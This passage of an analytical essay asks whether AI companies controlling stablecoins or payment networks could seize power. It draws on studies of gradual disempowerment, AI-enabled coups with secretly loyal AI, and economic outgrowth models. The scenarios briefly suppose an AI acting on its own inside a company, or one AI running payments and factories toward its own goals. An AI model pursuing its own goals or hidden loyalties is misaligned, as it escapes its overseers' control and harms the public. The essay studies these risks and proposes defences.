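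Ordinary workers also have power because governments need them. Since the industrial revolution, states have needed educated workers to become rich and well armed, and those workers could strike, emigrate or vote. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could get its revenue from a few companies with data centres and lose little by ignoring everybody else. People might still receive a generous income from the state, but they would have no way to insist on it.

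AI could also let people get more done with money. Rich people often struggle to buy talent today because it is scarce, they may not recognize it, and the most talented people often care about things other than pay. Anybody with enough computing power could copy an excellent AI engineer a million times. An issuer with a large income could then buy research, lobbying and legal work without persuading many people to join it.

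*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could gradually lose control without a coup or an AI that seeks power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to take part. As AI takes over people's roles, each institution has less reason to do what people want, and changes in one weaken people's influence over the others. For instance, a government that depends on AI companies for taxes has less reason to listen to voters who want to regulate those companies. In this account, an AI company's payment network might contribute to the loss of control, as might thousands of other products.

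Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more sudden version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army or government later adopted. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. Their proposed defences include rules against AI helping with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the most capable systems.

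None of the three routes requires control of payments. Money might help with the second, because a rich company could buy a supplier of military software, though governments usually review such purchases. In that case, control of the software would matter more than control of the means of payment.

So automation changes the objection but doesn't remove it, because property still needs people or machines to enforce it. If the army's machines obey an elected government, that government can seize an AI company's reserves more easily than before, because there are no soldiers who might hesitate. If the machines obey the company, it doesn't need a coin to take control of the country. An issuer would gain most during a long period in which anyone could buy AI workers, the state still protected property, and nobody had yet used obedient machines to take what they wanted.

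### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In a Forethought study, Davidson also considered whether a country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by outgrowing all the others. Economies have mostly grown exponentially in recent history, and two countries that both grow at 3 percent a year keep the same relative size. AI that could do any job might change this. A country could turn output into more AI workers, who would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as it grew.

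Suppose an economy's growth rate is *k* times its output, *Y*. If output starts at *Y*₀, it reaches *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) after *t* years. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth. With an invented value of 0.0005 for *k*, an economy of size 60 initially grows at 3 percent a year and one of size 40 at 2 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
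| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output a few months later, so actual growth would have to slow before then. But the larger economy could already be far ahead.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. If the other countries trade freely, they grow like one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

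The leader would also have to do without some of what it now imports. For example, no country can make advanced computer chips alone, because the necessary machines come from ASML, a Dutch company. Suddenly ending trade might cut everybody's output to a third of its current level. A leader whose economy doubled every year would recover from that in under two years, or it could instead withdraw from trade gradually.

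Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious problem. It's easier to copy an invention than to make it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. American AI companies would want to sell their services to German factories because Germany has many of the machines and skilled workers. The new robots would then be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson thinks a group that had staged a coup might forbid them, using obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or that democratic allies might do so together to outgrow authoritarian countries.

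Critics reply that copying might be too slow to matter. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, a company that took a year to copy a robot would end up with one a century out of date at today's pace of progress. This is convincing if only the leader has advanced AI. If the German company can use AI that is nearly as good, copying speeds up too. The argument depends heavily on how far behind the others are and on whether the leader sells them its best systems.

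Even a huge economic lead might not bring domination. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't give either of them orders, because both have nuclear weapons. To dominate such countries, an economic leader would need technology that could reliably destroy or stop those weapons. Much faster growth might eventually produce that technology, but the other countries would have a strong reason to act first.

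To do this, a company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. The government would also have to let it happen. The world's existing capital is worth about $400 trillion. If the company began with $1 trillion of robots and factories that could build copies of themselves, it would need nine doublings to reach $512 trillion. If it had nine months before rivals caught up, it would have to double its stock every month. Davidson at first expected doublings to take about a year but later thought faster ones more plausible. He considers the whole scenario possible but unlikely.

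### RAND's decisive economic advantage

RAND models a similar race between two groups of countries, a leader and a follower. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance. A leader with this advantage could dominate the follower but might not choose to.

The gap in income per person between the leader and the follower depends on gaps in the quality of technology, the amount of work AI does, and capital. The ratio of their incomes equals the capital ratio raised to the power 0.3, times the product of the other two ratios raised to the power 0.7. If the leader's technology is twice as good, its AI does three times as much work, and it has four times the capital, its income per person is about 5.3 times as high. A shortage of computing hardware can limit how much work AI does.

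A lead can reinforce itself in several ways. Better AI may speed up the development of still better AI. Wide use of AI may provide experience that improves it, which encourages wider use. A richer leader may also buy more hardware, run more AI on it and become richer still. Suppose that leads in technology and in use would each shrink by about 20 percent a year if left alone. The feedback between use and technology can still make both leads grow if the effect of use on technology, multiplied by the effect of technology on use, is greater than 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. When RAND sets both effects at 0.9, the product is 0.81, so the leads grow.

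RAND ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. About a fifth ended with the two sides converging. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. That share depends on which assumptions RAND put into the draw, so it isn't a 50 percent probability. The measure of whether technological leads reinforce themselves ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, so they did in about 62 percent of the runs. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, which means close to four in five of them reached such a gap, compared with about one in 18 of the others.

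The follower's chances depended on the same assumption. RAND simulated the follower strongly restricting the leader's access to computing and supplies once the leader was five times richer. These restrictions prevented 93 percent of the hundredfold gaps that came from wider use or reinvestment, but only 12 percent of those in runs with self-improving technology. The model leaves out alliances and most political responses, and it assumes that people keep control of their AI, so it can't be used to predict what an AI acting on its own would do.

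### What payment control would add

Neither model includes money or payments, but we can estimate how much the income from issuing money would help. Suppose a company that had issued $5 trillion of coins added a year's interest, about $200 billion, to the $1 trillion of self-copying capital in Davidson's example. It would then overtake the rest of the world about a quarter of a doubling sooner. That is about eight days if capital doubled every month, or about three months if it doubled every year, though at the yearly rate the company would still need more than eight years.

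In RAND's model, the income would matter most for reinvestment in hardware. RAND tests reinvestment levels equivalent to 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year, and $200 billion is about 0.7 percent of American GDP. The money would be useful, but reinvestment caused few of the hundredfold gaps, and the follower could usually prevent the ones it did cause.

Besides earning income, an operator that controls who can pay whom could block foreign companies from buying the leader's technology and see who was trying to get it through intermediaries. This might help limit the spread of technology, which Davidson considers the main obstacle. But a government can already do much of this with export controls and sanctions, and a company that wanted to keep its technology secret could refuse to sell it. Payment control therefore seems to add only modestly to a lead in AI and to be a poor substitute for one.

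### An economy that hardly uses money

Advanced AI might also make money much less important. In *Will Artificial Intelligence kill off money?*, the economist Landau imagines machines that carry out all economic activity, keep accounts with each other and never default. A single AI with enough information could decide what to produce and who should get it, so nobody would need to pay for anything. Landau suggests that money becoming irrelevant would be the best sign that AI had taken over.

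An AI that took over would then have no reason to control payments, because it would already control what money could buy. But this scenario requires one system, or several that cooperate almost perfectly, to plan the whole economy. If many companies, governments and AI systems still had different goals, they would need prices to allocate limited electricity or chips. Landau also thinks people will need money more than ever if they remain in control of an automated economy, because it lets them choose for themselves.

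Control of payments is most valuable in an economy with many independent buyers and sellers, but they are also the ones who can switch to another network or complain to a government.

### Three scenarios

The table takes three imagined cases through all four steps of the argument.

| | A coin in a strong state | The same coin in a small country with a failing currency | A payment network for a mostly automated economy |
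|---|---|---|---|
| Wide adoption | Possible | Likely if people trust the coin | Possible, but AI agents can switch |
| Income or control | Yes | Little income, a lot of control | Yes |
| Power beyond payments | **Breaks here**: influence, not control | Often | **Breaks here** unless the operator also controls the machines |
| Survival against resistance | Unlikely | **Breaks here** if a stronger state objects | Depends on who controls the machines |

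In a strong state such as the United States, an AI company might add a dollar stablecoin to a popular assistant, and people might come to hold $1 trillion of it. After paying its distributors, the company would keep about $15.6 billion in interest a year, about equal to total spending on the 2024 federal elections. With that income, it could become a formidable lobbyist and might get favourable rules on stablecoins or delay a law on AI safety.

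Suppose the company blocks donations to a senator who wants to regulate it. The senator's lawyers would go to court, and the payments would probably resume within days. If the company refused to restore them, regulators could freeze its reserves and replace its managers while customers kept spending. The company would do much better to donate to the senator's opponent, as any rich company can. Several technology companies already earn more than $15.6 billion a year without governing the United States. An AI acting on its own inside the company would face the same obstacles as soon as anybody noticed it.

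In this scenario, the company would gain more control over the country if the government also depended on it for other reasons, for example because its AI ran the tax office and the air force. But the company could then threaten to withdraw the AI, which would frighten ministers much more than losing the coin.

**A small country.** The same company offers its coin in a country with a GDP of $20 billion, high inflation and distrusted banks. People soon hold $3 billion of coins. The company earns only $120 million a year from them, but most wages and rents are now paid in the coin, and the company could freeze the accounts of any minister or newspaper. It asks for cheap land, free electricity and no taxes. The government would probably agree, because a prime minister facing an election can't easily risk a payments crisis like Panama's in 1988 by refusing.

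The company would find it harder to choose the government. A ruler like Noriega could pay the soldiers first, issue cheques and blame foreigners for the remaining hardship. Ordinary people would suffer most, which would give them a reason to switch to another company's stablecoin.

If the company did come to dominate the country, its position would depend on stronger states. The United Fruit Company of Boston owned much of Guatemala's best land and controlled its main railway and Atlantic port. When an elected government took some of the land in the early 1950s, the CIA organized a coup against it, though historians disagree about how much the CIA acted for the company's sake. A few years later, an American antitrust case forced United Fruit to give up part of its business. An AI company could be powerful in a small country for decades and still have to obey courts in its home country.

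This is the most plausible of the three scenarios, and it could do a great deal of harm. It would meet the weaker standard of lasting dominance over one country, but it wouldn't naturally lead to world domination, because the countries most open to it are small and poor. Ten economies of this size would together account for less than 0.2 percent of world output.

**An automated economy.** In this scenario, AI systems run most factories, farms, power stations and transport, and pay each other through one company's network. A fee of 0.1 percent on $500 trillion of payments a year would bring in $500 billion. The company could stop a steelworks from buying electricity, or a police force from repairing its drones. People might no longer know how to do these jobs by hand.

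Yet a power station keeps working when a payment fails, unless somebody tells it to stop. If the government or another company controls the AI at the power station, it can order the station to keep supplying the police and settle the bill later, as Panamanians and the Irish did with cheques. Machines could probably arrange this credit faster than people. The operator could cause chaos for some hours or days, and then the others would start using another means of payment.

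The operator would be far more powerful if the network also controlled whether machines could act. Suppose that every robot had to check with the network before each job to prove who it worked for and what it was allowed to do. Engineers might build it this way, for example, to stop stolen robots from being used. Closing a robot's account would then switch it off, and the operator could disable a robotic police force as easily as a bank cancels a card. Control of the network would also bring far more power if one AI model ran both the network and most of the factories, and pursued its own goals in both.

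Events could also move too quickly for a government to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in ten years, while people and institutions work at their usual speed. Officials took about two and a half years to stop Facebook's Libra. At ten times the normal pace, about 25 years' worth of progress would happen in that time, and a network that controlled only shops at the start might control the army's supplies by the end. A government that wanted to avoid this would have to separate permission to operate from payment before it automated its police and army, since afterwards it might need the operator's help to do so.
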